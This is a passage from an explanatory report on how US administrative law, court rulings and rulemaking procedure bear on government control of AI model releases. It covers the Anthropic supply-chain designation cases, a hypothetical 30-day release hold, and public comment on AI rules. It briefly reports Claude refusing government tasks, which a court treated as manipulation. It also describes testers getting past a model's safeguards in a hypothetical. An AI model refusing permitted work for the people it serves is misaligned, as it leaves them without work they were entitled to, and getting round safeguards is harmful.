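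Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext for punishing Anthropic's public criticism. The government replied that an official may start out favoring a result, and cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court had accepted a decision of that kind. Lin pointed out that the agency in that case spent six weeks reconsidering. Michael, by contrast, produced his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. The department had worked with Anthropic for years without recording any supply chain concerns. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about a new contract.

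That email was not in the administrative record, but Lin admitted it under an exception for signs of bad faith. She said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

The government's best argument was that predicting supply chain risk lies within the department's special expertise, so a court should be at its most deferential when reviewing the decision. The phrasing echoes *Baltimore Gas*. Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she found no articulable basis, under any degree of deference, for suspecting that Anthropic would commit covert sabotage. On her reasoning, a court can defer to an agency's estimate of how likely a danger is, but the agency must first offer some facts from which the danger could follow.

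The government also argued that its procedural mistakes were harmless. The argument has some merit, since Hegseth had announced his decision as final before anyone wrote the memorandum. But an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. Lin held that fuller information might still have changed Hegseth's mind, despite his commitment to the decision.

The government asked Judge Lin to send the designation back for a better explanation but leave it in force in the meantime, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. In deciding whether to do this, courts weigh the seriousness of the agency's errors against the disruption that setting the decision aside would cause. The errors in this case were substantive as well as procedural, and the government had shown no harm from the preliminary injunction that had already blocked the designation for five months.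 Lin therefore set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction. The department could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

The ruling is an uncertain guide to orders about releases. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and this one did not rest on the APA alone, since Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Officials had also publicized their motives on social media, and a more discreet agency would leave a judge much less evidence. In one respect, though, an agency holding back a model would be in a weaker position than the Department of War. The Department could at least argue that a customer may choose its suppliers, but an agency that stops a company from selling to anyone could not.

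### The parallel designation in Washington

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 the court refused to pause it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces much of the order, in which the judges weighed the harms to each side and left the merits for later. As quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains vital AI technology during a war. They expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, but noted that its precise financial losses were unclear, according to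 the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

At the hearing in May, two of the three judges treated the difficulty of understanding AI models as a reason to defer to the department. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, because every frontier model is a black box and the department had singled out one. If Rao's view prevails, an agency could justify restricting almost any model by pointing out that nobody fully understands it.

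On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how much the ruling depended on the difference in wording between the two statutes. Lin's statute concerns an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while the one before Katsas covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whether or not its motives are good. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

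The majority also required less evidence. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

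The statutes' different wording does not fully explain why the courts disagreed. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Lin found only boilerplate about alternatives, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow, uncertain, system-by-system review of Claude's uses. The D.C. Circuit also found no link between Anthropic's public advocacy and the designation, whereas Lin had found retaliation. An agency with the same file would have an easier time before Katsas than before Lin.

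Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate", in a list beginning with sabotage, should mean something deceptive or subversive, and that the majority would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected the government to appeal in the California case. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) later reported that the injunction there stood and that nothing further had happened.

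Five weeks before the Anthropic ruling, a different panel of the same court required more process from the government but was more lenient about the remedy. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) considered another company on the list of Chinese military companies, a maker of laser sensors for cars. He decided the case under the Constitution's guarantee of due process and did not reach the APA. Because the listing damaged Hesai's reputation and disqualified it from certain government contracts, the Secretary had to show the company his unclassified evidence and let it respond before he made the decision final.

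The government argued that advance notice might help companies hide their ties to Beijing. Garcia wanted a specific explanation of how that would happen with Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was on the list. The government also argued that Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the outcome. The court said it could not presume a response would have made no difference, since Hesai never had the chance to answer the evidence against it.

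Hesai won on all of these points but stayed on the list because the court sent the matter back without setting the designation aside, as it had done in earlier national security cases. Lin distinguished *Hesai* as involving purely procedural errors. In the September Anthropic ruling, the D.C. Circuit held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. So a developer with a protected interest at stake can expect to see the unclassified evidence before a hold takes effect, unless the agency persuades a court that it could not wait.

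### Two justifications for the same hold

Suppose Congress allows an agency to delay a model for up to 30 days if its release would create a serious risk of cyberattack, and tells the agency to weigh the cost to lawful users. The agency runs a set of cyberattack tasks. The new model, Model B, completes 60% of them, while its predecessor completed 20%. Here is a justification that would probably fail:

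> Model B poses an unacceptable risk to national security. It completed 60% of our cyberattack tasks, three times as many as its predecessor, and could break into any computer network in the country. The developer has also repeatedly attacked our testing program in the press. No less restrictive measure is reasonably available. We are therefore delaying the model's release for 30 days.

Now suppose the agency had the same test results and wrote this instead:

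> We are delaying the public release of Model B for 30 days. In our tests it completed 60 of 100 cyberattack tasks, compared with 20 for its predecessor and 24 for the best rival model now on sale. Model B failed every task against a well-defended network, but it broke into hospital record systems through software flaws that the manufacturers say they need about four weeks to fix. Our testers got past the developer's safeguards in 14 of 20 attempts. We do not know how many attackers would use the model, or how closely our tasks resemble real networks. We think a short delay is justified because the harm to patients could be grave and the fixes are on their way. We considered watching for misuse after release, but that would catch attackers too late. The developer could build a better filter, but expects this to take two months. We are allowing access for verified security teams from today.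 The developer estimates that the delay will cost it $40 million, and small firms will have to wait for a useful tool. We accept both consequences for 30 days. In January we said that we would not delay a model on test results alone. No model had then completed more than a quarter of these tasks, and Model B's results have led us to change that policy.

| *State Farm* question | First justification | Second justification |
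|---|---|---|
| Did the agency rely on factors Congress did not intend? | Yes. It held press criticism against the developer. | No. It weighed cyberattack risk against the cost to users, as the statute requires. |
| Did it miss an important aspect of the problem? | Yes. It ignored costs and rival models, and named no alternative. | Probably not. It compared rivals, counted costs and adopted one of the alternatives in part. |
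| Does the explanation run counter to the evidence? | Yes. Model B failed against every well-defended network. | No. It limited its claim to the systems that Model B broke into. |
| Is the explanation too implausible to be a matter of judgment or expertise? | Arguably. Nothing explains what 30 days would achieve. | No. The manufacturers need about four weeks to fix the flaws. |

The score is the same in both versions, and the rise from 20% to 60% by itself shows only that the model has improved at the agency's test. A court would want to know what the tasks were and whether success at them gives attackers something they lack today. In his June 12 letter to Anthropic, Lutnick similarly named a danger without explaining which capabilities created it.

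Even the evidence of improvement depends on the number of tasks. If the agency tested each model on only ten, the scores would be six and two. If the models were equally capable and completed eight tasks between them, the new model would still complete six or more of the eight about one time in twelve by luck alone. With 100 tasks each, luck would not be a believable explanation for scores of 60 and 20. A judge given only the percentages could not tell these cases apart.

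The second justification relies on the kind of prediction to which courts defer most. Nobody can calculate how many criminals would use Model B in its first month, and the agency admits this. Under *Baltimore Gas*, a court should accept a reasoned guess. It would defer less on the four-week estimate, because the agency can document that figure by keeping the manufacturers' letters.

The agency could still lose if its emails revealed that officials had decided on a hold before testing began. The developer would then cite *Department of Commerce*, and a well-written explanation would not help. A court might also ask why the agency had not sent the developer its unclassified results and waited a few days for a reply, as *Hesai* suggests it should. Agencies may object that a real emergency leaves no time for any of this, but the second version is only about 250 words long. Most of the work is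 testing the model and phoning manufacturers, which a careful agency would want to do before holding a model anyway.

### The same decision with better reasons

Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court decides whether a reasonable official could have made the choice on the evidence available, so two opposite decisions can both pass. A court could therefore uphold the second justification even if the hold was a mistake, perhaps because no one would have attacked the hospitals and the delay only kept a good tool from the people defending them. A developer cannot use this kind of review to have a judge decide whether its model is safe.

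A challenger who wins in court may still face the same outcome. After the Supreme Court rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's order in *Chenery*, the Commission reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and the policy of the statute. The Court upheld the new order in 1947. Under *Regents*, an agency that loses in this way can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision and give new reasons.

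Agencies use the second option freely. During Hesai's first lawsuit, the Secretary of Defense withdrew the listing and immediately reissued it with additional grounds. The Secretary listed Hesai again in June 2026, two months before the company won its appeal, and listed DJI on the same day with several new reasons. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Department of War also reconsidered its designation of Anthropic in June and reaffirmed it.

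Having to try again still burdens an agency, because it must commit itself to facts that the other side can check, and some claims do not hold up. The Department of War first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, but gave up the claim once it had to defend it. Trying again also takes time, which an agency may not have. The government dropped the census question soon after the Supreme Court's ruling because it had to start printing the 2020 forms.

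A 30-day hold favors the agency because it would likely expire before a court reached a final judgment. Anthropic sued over the supply chain designations on March 9 and waited until August 27 for Lin's final judgment, more than five times as long as the hold would last. A court might still hear the case after the hold expired if the agency seemed likely to do the same thing again, an exception Garcia mentioned in the DJI case, but by then the model would already be on sale. Only an emergency order could release it sooner. Anthropic obtained one in California after 18 days, while the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse one.

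## How does the public take part in writing a rule?

Anyone may comment on a rule that a federal agency proposes, including people who have never built or used an AI model. Section 553 of the APA creates this right in a few short paragraphs, and judges have supplied most of the detail since the 1970s. Most export controls are exempt from this comment process.

A Commerce Department proposal from September 2024 shows how the process begins. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed the year before. The rule would have required developers to report every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). Developers would then have had to answer questions about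 their safety tests and the security of their weights. The rule would not have stopped any release.

### From proposal to final rule

The agency starts by publishing a notice that cites its legal authority and contains either the draft rule or "a description of the subjects and issues involved". BIS published the full draft. It asked for comments on all of it, especially on how often companies should report, how to store the sensitive information they submitted, and whether the computing threshold was right. It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

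An agency must also disclose the data behind its proposal, although section 553 does not mention data. The D.C. Circuit developed this requirement in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a dispute over dust limits for new cement plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had based the limits partly on tests at existing plants, but it released the full results and methods only after adopting the limits. The court held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency". It sent the limits back so that EPA could address the manufacturers' criticisms of the tests, and it upheld the limits in 1975.

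Under *Portland Cement*, an agency cannot release only the parts of a study that suit it. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the Federal Communications Commission relied on staff studies of whether internet service over power lines would interfere with amateur radio. It published the studies with passages blacked out, and the D.C. Circuit ordered it to release the rest for comment. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, objected that *Portland Cement* has no basis in the text of the APA. He now sits on the Supreme Court, so agencies have some reason to think the doctrine may not last.

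The doctrine matters more for a rule based on a capability test than for one based on computing power. BIS could support its threshold with a published survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI, which any commenter could look up. But if an agency turned the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 into a binding threshold, outsiders would need to know roughly what the tasks were and how models had scored to judge whether the benchmark measured anything dangerous. Neither *Portland Cement* nor the radio case involved classified material, so it is uncertain how much the agency would have to publish.

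The APA sets no minimum length for the comment period. A 1993 executive order tells agencies to allow at least 60 days in most cases, but BIS allowed 30. A company could submit confidential information if it also supplied a version that BIS could post online. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, commented that the proposal was a promising first step and recommended improvements.

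The agency then has to answer every significant comment. A comment is significant when, if correct, it would give the agency a reason to change the rule. In *Portland Cement*, for example, the court said a critic who finds a sampling error must explain why the error could have affected the results.

Suppose an agency wants its rule to cover any model that completes at least 50 of 100 cyberattack tasks, and its best evidence is a model that completed 60. The agency can respond briefly to a comment that just calls the tasks unrealistic. But suppose another commenter shows that solutions to 30 of the tasks were online before the developer trained the model. If the model memorized all 30, it solved only 30 of the other 70, or 43%, which is below the agency's 50% threshold. If the agency adopts the test without addressing this point, it could lose in court even if the rest of its evidence is good.

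In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a federal plan for cutting ozone pollution in 23 states because EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one objection from commenters. They had warned that the plan's reasoning might not hold if some states dropped out, and court rulings then removed 12 of them. The vote was 5–4, and the dissenters doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly.

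Finally, the agency publishes the rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. In practice these statements are usually long, because courts use them to test the agency's reasoning under *State Farm*. The process takes from several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. For economically important rules, review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs typically adds several months.

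BIS had not adopted a final rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025.

### How far the final rule may depart from the proposal

An agency can change its proposal after taking comments, since comments would otherwise be pointless. But courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which means roughly that the people affected should have anticipated the change. Without this limit, an agency could propose a harmless rule and adopt a very different one. If the final rule fails the test, the agency must publish a new notice and take comments again.

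Suppose an agency proposes that developers must notify it 30 days before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. After reading the comments, it wants to lower the threshold to 10^25. The Institute for Law & AI's paper, written when BIS made its proposal, noted that developers had trained the most capable models of the time with 5×10^25 operations or fewer. A developer whose model used 5×10^25 operations would have had little reason to comment, because the model was at half the proposed threshold, but it would be at five times the new one. If the notice mentioned only 10^26, the agency would probably need to issue a new notice.

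The agency could reply that everyone expects numbers to change during a rulemaking. Courts do accept changes of degree, so a cut from 10^26 to 9×10^25 would probably survive. Whether a tenfold cut survives depends largely on what the agency wrote in its notice. If it asked whether 10^25 would be better and estimated how many developers that would affect, it gave fair warning. A general invitation to comment on all aspects of the proposal does not help much, because an agency could use it to justify any change.

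BIS's actual notice was somewhere in between. It specifically sought comments on the threshold and said it expected to update the technical conditions over time. But it also certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, because only well-resourced technology companies could exceed the threshold. BIS could probably have lowered the number somewhat without a new notice. A tenfold cut would have been riskier, particularly if it covered companies that BIS had suggested would not be affected.

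Switching from computing power to a capability test would almost certainly require a new notice. Developers can estimate how much computing power a model will need before they train it, but they generally cannot measure its capabilities until afterwards. Commenters would also raise different issues, such as which tasks to include, where to set the pass mark and who should run the test. In *United Mine Workers v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2005), the agency had proposed a minimum air speed of 300 feet per minute in the tunnels that hold conveyor belts, then adopted a maximum of 500. Although both limits concerned air speed, the D.C. Circuit struck down the maximum because the agency had not told the public it was considering one.

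An agency in BIS's position would have one argument left, that the 2024 proposal gave notice of a capability test because it defined the models of concern partly by their capabilities, including their skill at finding software vulnerabilities. But only computing power triggered the duty to report, and BIS did not describe any test. The agency also could not rely on some commenters' recommendations of a capability test, because courts generally expect notice to come from the agency itself and do not require developers to read each other's comments to learn what the government might do.

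Here is how the most likely changes would fare:

| Change from the 10^26 proposal | New notice needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25, never mentioned in the proposal | Probably | It covers developers who had no reason to comment |
| Threshold of 10^25, listed as an option with evidence | No | Affected developers had a fair chance to object |
| Capability test in place of computing power | Almost certainly | It raises new questions about tasks, scores and testers |
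| 10^26, but only for models costing over $100 million to train | Probably not | It narrows the rule, though supporters of wide coverage could object |
| Open-weight models added to a rule proposed only for closed ones | Almost certainly | The proposal told open developers that they were safe |
| No rule at all | No | Everyone knows that an agency may drop a proposal |

The reasoning in *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985) applies to open-weight models. The Agriculture Department proposed new limits on the foods it buys for low-income mothers and children. In the proposal, it discussed sugar in cereal and juice but left flavored milk on the approved list. After people complained, the department removed flavored milk in the final rule. An appeals court ordered a new round of comments because the chocolate industry had reasonably assumed that flavored milk was not at issue.

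The hardest cases are those in which an agency adopts the opposite of what it proposed. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Labor Department had proposed extending minimum wage and overtime protection to certain home-care workers, then decided against it. The Supreme Court found that result reasonably foreseeable. Two years earlier, in *Environmental Integrity Project v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit had rejected what it called a "surprise switcheroo", in which EPA proposed one reading of its air-monitoring rules and adopted the reverse. The cases are hard to reconcile completely, but one difference is that the Labor Department withdrew a proposed change, while EPA imposed an interpretation it had proposed to reject.

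An agency can avoid most of this trouble by proposing several options at the start and publishing the evidence for each. The notice will be longer, but writing it takes less time than a second round of comments. Later updates will still normally need their own notices. In the 1990s, the United States controlled exports of supercomputers according to how many operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers quickly reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. An agency that expects AI thresholds to become outdated as quickly could include a formula for updating them in the original rule and take comments on the formula.

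### Consultations with fewer duties

Officials often ask for the public's views without proposing a rule. These consultations can be useful and attract serious comments, but if the agency ignores a comment, the commenter usually has no legal claim.

| Procedure | Example for AI | When people can comment | Must the agency answer? | Does the result bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rule | BIS reporting proposal, 2024 | Before adoption | Yes, if the comment is significant | Yes, once final |
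| Interim final rule | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Usually after it takes effect | Only where the APA's duties apply | Yes |
| Request for information or comment | Open-weights inquiry, 2024 | Before any proposal exists | No | No |
| Draft guidance or voluntary standard | NIST drafts on misuse, 2024 and 2025 | Before the final version | Generally no | No |
| Briefing or listening session | BIS briefing on the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | At the event, if at all | No | No |

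The largest of these exercises for frontier models concerned open weights. Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to consult the public about their risks and benefits. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened the inquiry in February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA published it in the Federal Register as a notice rather than a proposed rule and gave people 30 days to respond.

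NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. In its comments, Hugging Face (2024) drew on its experience running a widely used platform for sharing open models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used its *Comments to NTIA* to compare restrictions on open models to past attempts to restrict encryption, and predicted that restricting open models would slow innovation without reducing the risk.

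NTIA published its conclusions that July in a report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), based largely on what it had heard. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out the three options it considered, which were restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring because the evidence did not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It asked whether open weights added risks beyond those of closed models and other existing technology, which is a more useful question than whether anyone could misuse them.

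NTIA acknowledged that, under its approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had built or released a dangerous model. It therefore recommended that the government develop indicators and thresholds for action in advance. Tse and colleagues noted that open-weight models still had no thresholds of their own two years later. The commenters could do little about this, because a report's recommendation creates no duty that a court can enforce.

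NIST's drafts on misuse risk came closer to telling developers when to release a model. In July 2024 its AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advised developers to estimate, before building a model, how people might misuse it, and to make sure before deployment that they could manage the risk. After taking public comments, the institute issued a second draft in January 2025 that added guidance on chemical, biological and cyber risks, paid more attention to open models, and described what companies other than the original developer could do. Public comments therefore influenced the text, but developers could ignore either draft without penalty.

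The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, has explained why such drafts are not rules. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) describes an earlier NIST notice seeking comments on draft guidance. GAO had decided the draft was an interim step because NIST planned to revise it and it did not change anyone's rights or obligations. To make the misuse guidelines compulsory, an agency would normally have to propose them as a rule and take comments again.

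### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government's most ambitious rule on model weights took effect before the comment period. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not open weights. The threshold for controlling weights was adjustable and based on computing power, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

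BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect without a prior proposal and which the agency may revise after hearing from the public. The official record (BIS, 2025) gives an effective date of January 13, two days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register and BIS held an online public briefing.

Comments were due by May 15, the same day companies had to start complying with most of the rule, as the law firm Faegre Drinker noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). BIS therefore had no time to consider the last comments before its requirements began to apply. By mid-May the docket held 67 comments, about a fifth as many as NTIA had received in an inquiry with no legal force. The rule's technical subject may account for some of the difference, but people also have less reason to comment once an agency has decided.

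Two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO found that BIS had not rescinded the rule, although Harvard Law Review and many others described the announcement as a rescission. BIS wrote in the web version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. When GAO asked, the department confirmed that it had not yet taken the steps needed to remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations.

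In its decision of May 12, 2026, GAO treated the refusal to enforce separately from the planned rescission, which had not yet happened. The refusal was already complete, applied to everyone, and set out how officials should act in the future. GAO concluded that the refusal was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. BIS had not sent this one. The department argued that a press release about enforcement was not final action that a court could review, but GAO answered that Congress's power to oversee rules does not depend on whether a company could sue.

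Companies meanwhile had to decide whether to follow a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. When Lutnick restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by private letter in June 2026, the United States still had this published rule on model weights, which applied to every developer above the threshold, but the government was not enforcing it. The rule might not have helped him, because it covered exports of the weights themselves, which Fable 5's users never receive.

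The replacement took much longer than the administration had suggested. In 2025, Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reported that the department planned to formalize the rescission shortly. That September, BIS listed a notice of proposed rulemaking for a replacement on its agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Such a notice would have let the public comment in advance. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reported that the department instead sent a draft to other agencies in February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13. The public learned the contents of one version because Reuters had seen a document.

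BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, 18 months after the press release. It used another interim final rule, which took effect the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most of the new rule covers foreign companies' remote access to advanced chips, but it also removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. BIS both created and abolished the control without first publishing a proposal for comment.

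In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The arrangement also makes commenting harder, because commenters must address their objections to an agency that did not write the rule. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

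## Does public participation change rules or make them more accepted?

Public comments do change federal rules, but mostly in the ways businesses want. An ordinary comment period does little to raise people's opinion of an agency, though more active consultation does better. Almost none of this evidence is about AI, so some of it may not apply to a rule on model release.

### Which comments change a rule

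Researchers usually measure influence by comparing the proposed rule with the final one and checking which commenters got what they asked for. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. In that sample, businesses wrote more than 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%, according to the Center for American Progress.

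Money seems to matter among organizations too. Carpenter and colleagues, in *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, examined more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Of the 6,000 organizations they identified, the wealthier ones were more likely to comment and more successful at changing the rules. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies are also especially responsive to coalitions of different kinds of organizations.

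Businesses might also succeed because they send better comments. Cuéllar's *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy* (2004) tested this on thousands of comments about financial privacy, nuclear regulation and campaign finance. Comments from individuals were far less sophisticated than those from organized interests, and unsophisticated comments were less likely to succeed even when Cuéllar controlled for who sent them. Better arguments might therefore help ordinary people, although this correlation cannot prove it.

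Cuéllar's financial privacy case is the closest to a rule on model release, because it also involved national security. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress told the Treasury Department to write rules that would help investigators obtain bank records. Cuéllar reports that more than 70% of the comments came from individuals worried about privacy, but Treasury did not mention privacy when it explained the final rule. It did make changes that financial institutions wanted, such as normally limiting a bank's search to accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six. Treasury did not add an audit of investigators' requests or an expiration date for the rule.

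The individuals had given Treasury little it could act on. Several attacked the Patriot Act itself, which Treasury had no power to repeal. Privacy organizations apparently did not take part in the proceeding, perhaps because they were busy with other new laws, so nobody turned the public's worries into a specific request such as an audit.

Businesses also do well when they lobby outside the comment process. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that agencies had sent to the White House budget office for review. Rules were more likely to change during review when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

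### Mass comment campaigns

Advocacy groups often try to make up for a lack of money by asking many supporters to send form letters. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* summarizes a study by Steven Balla and colleagues of 22 Environmental Protection Agency rules and 1,049 batches of such letters. The agency was more likely to cite the groups' detailed comments than the form letters, and its changes to the rules matched the detailed comments more closely.

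Judge-Lord thinks this comparison misses the purpose of the letters. The same organization often sends both a legal analysis and many letters, which are meant to show that the analysis has public support. Judge-Lord therefore compared whole coalitions and rated how far each one got what it wanted. The sample included 31 rules with mass campaigns and 45 without, from 36 agencies.

There was little evidence that campaigns directly helped coalitions. Campaigns made members of Congress more likely to get involved, and coalitions did better when more members supported them. But members sided disproportionately with coalitions led by businesses, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. Campaigns could still have a real effect that these results don't show, because groups decide when to campaign partly by guessing whether they will win.

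A campaign can occasionally change the politics around a rule. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed its Do Not Call rule against unwanted sales calls, thousands of people wrote in to support it. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response deterred members of Congress whom the industry had expected to block the rule. Congress wrote the agency's authority into law the following year.

### Whether participation makes people accept a rule

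Psychologists who study procedural justice, such as Tom Tyler, have found that people judge authorities partly by how fairly they reach decisions. Much of the early experimental work concerned criminal procedure, where people deal with a judge or police officer in person, but most people affected by a federal rule never meet the officials who wrote it.

Feinstein and Walters, in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, tested whether people still care about procedure at that distance. They told 4,050 Americans that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. Each participant read about one randomly chosen procedure, then answered eight questions on topics such as the agency's fairness, legitimacy and trustworthiness. The table gives the average scores for some of the procedures.

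| Procedure | Average score, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Agency decides alone | 4.42 |
| Notice and comment | 4.57 |
| Panel of ordinary people, then notice and comment | 4.82 |
| Notice and comment, with outreach to groups that might not respond | 4.88 |
| Talks among airlines, pilots, safety advocates and passengers, then notice and comment | 5.05 |

Notice and comment alone raised the score by 0.15 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Adding talks among the affected groups raised it by 0.63 points, about half a standard deviation. Trump and Harris voters responded similarly. However, participants also read that the agency would publish the groups' proposal if they agreed on one, so they may have approved of the shared power as much as the discussion.

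Feinstein and Walters also review earlier experiments, which suggest that giving reasons may matter at least as much as taking comments. Jed Stiglitz found that reasons made people more satisfied with a decision and more likely to think the official was honest, particularly if a court might review the decision. Alexander Ruder and Neal Woods, who studied food and drug rules, found little support for the idea that fair procedures always make a rule more legitimate, but they found that an agency could lose legitimacy by openly skipping those procedures. The White House took that risk when it declined to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models.

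Experiments in Europe found that approval falls when a government rejects recommendations it requested from a citizens' panel, though explaining the rejection can reduce the drop. Researchers disagree about whether a fair procedure makes people more accepting of an outcome they dislike.

All of these experiments measured opinions. Feinstein and Walters asked how participants would view an airline that disobeyed the new retirement rule, and participants were more critical if the public had helped shape it. But people who condemn a company for breaking a rule might still break one themselves, and the experiment does not show how an AI developer would behave.

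### How much time participation takes

Legal scholars have argued for decades that added procedures "ossify" rulemaking, making it so slow that agencies give up on useful rules. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency's limit on fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change that one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had taken more than seven years on average to issue a workplace safety standard.

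However, Yackee and Yackee reported in 2010 that federal agencies still seemed able to act despite procedural requirements, usually in reasonable time. They also found signs that some requirements sped rules up, possibly because agencies rushed to finish before politicians could interfere.

Both sides can find support in the FAA's record. Feinstein and Walters calculated how long 5,827 of its proposed rules had been under consideration, excluding White House review. The median was 25 months, a quarter took 18 months or less, and a quarter took at least 51. These figures include research, drafting and internal disagreements, so they don't measure how much of the delay came from public comments. Comments are not the only cause of delay, since the Commerce Department took 18 months to rescind most of the AI Diffusion Rule without first proposing the change.

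The public seems fairly patient. In a second experiment, Feinstein and Walters asked 1,800 people to choose between pairs of procedures of different lengths. People preferred a procedure with notice and comment to a four-month one without it, even when taking comments added several years. But the rule concerned pilots' retirement age, and keeping it at 65 for another two years would do no serious harm. People might be less patient about a model that could help attackers break into hospitals, or about a useful tool that officials were holding back. A 25-month procedure would also outlast several generations of frontier models.

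### Fake comments and comments written by AI

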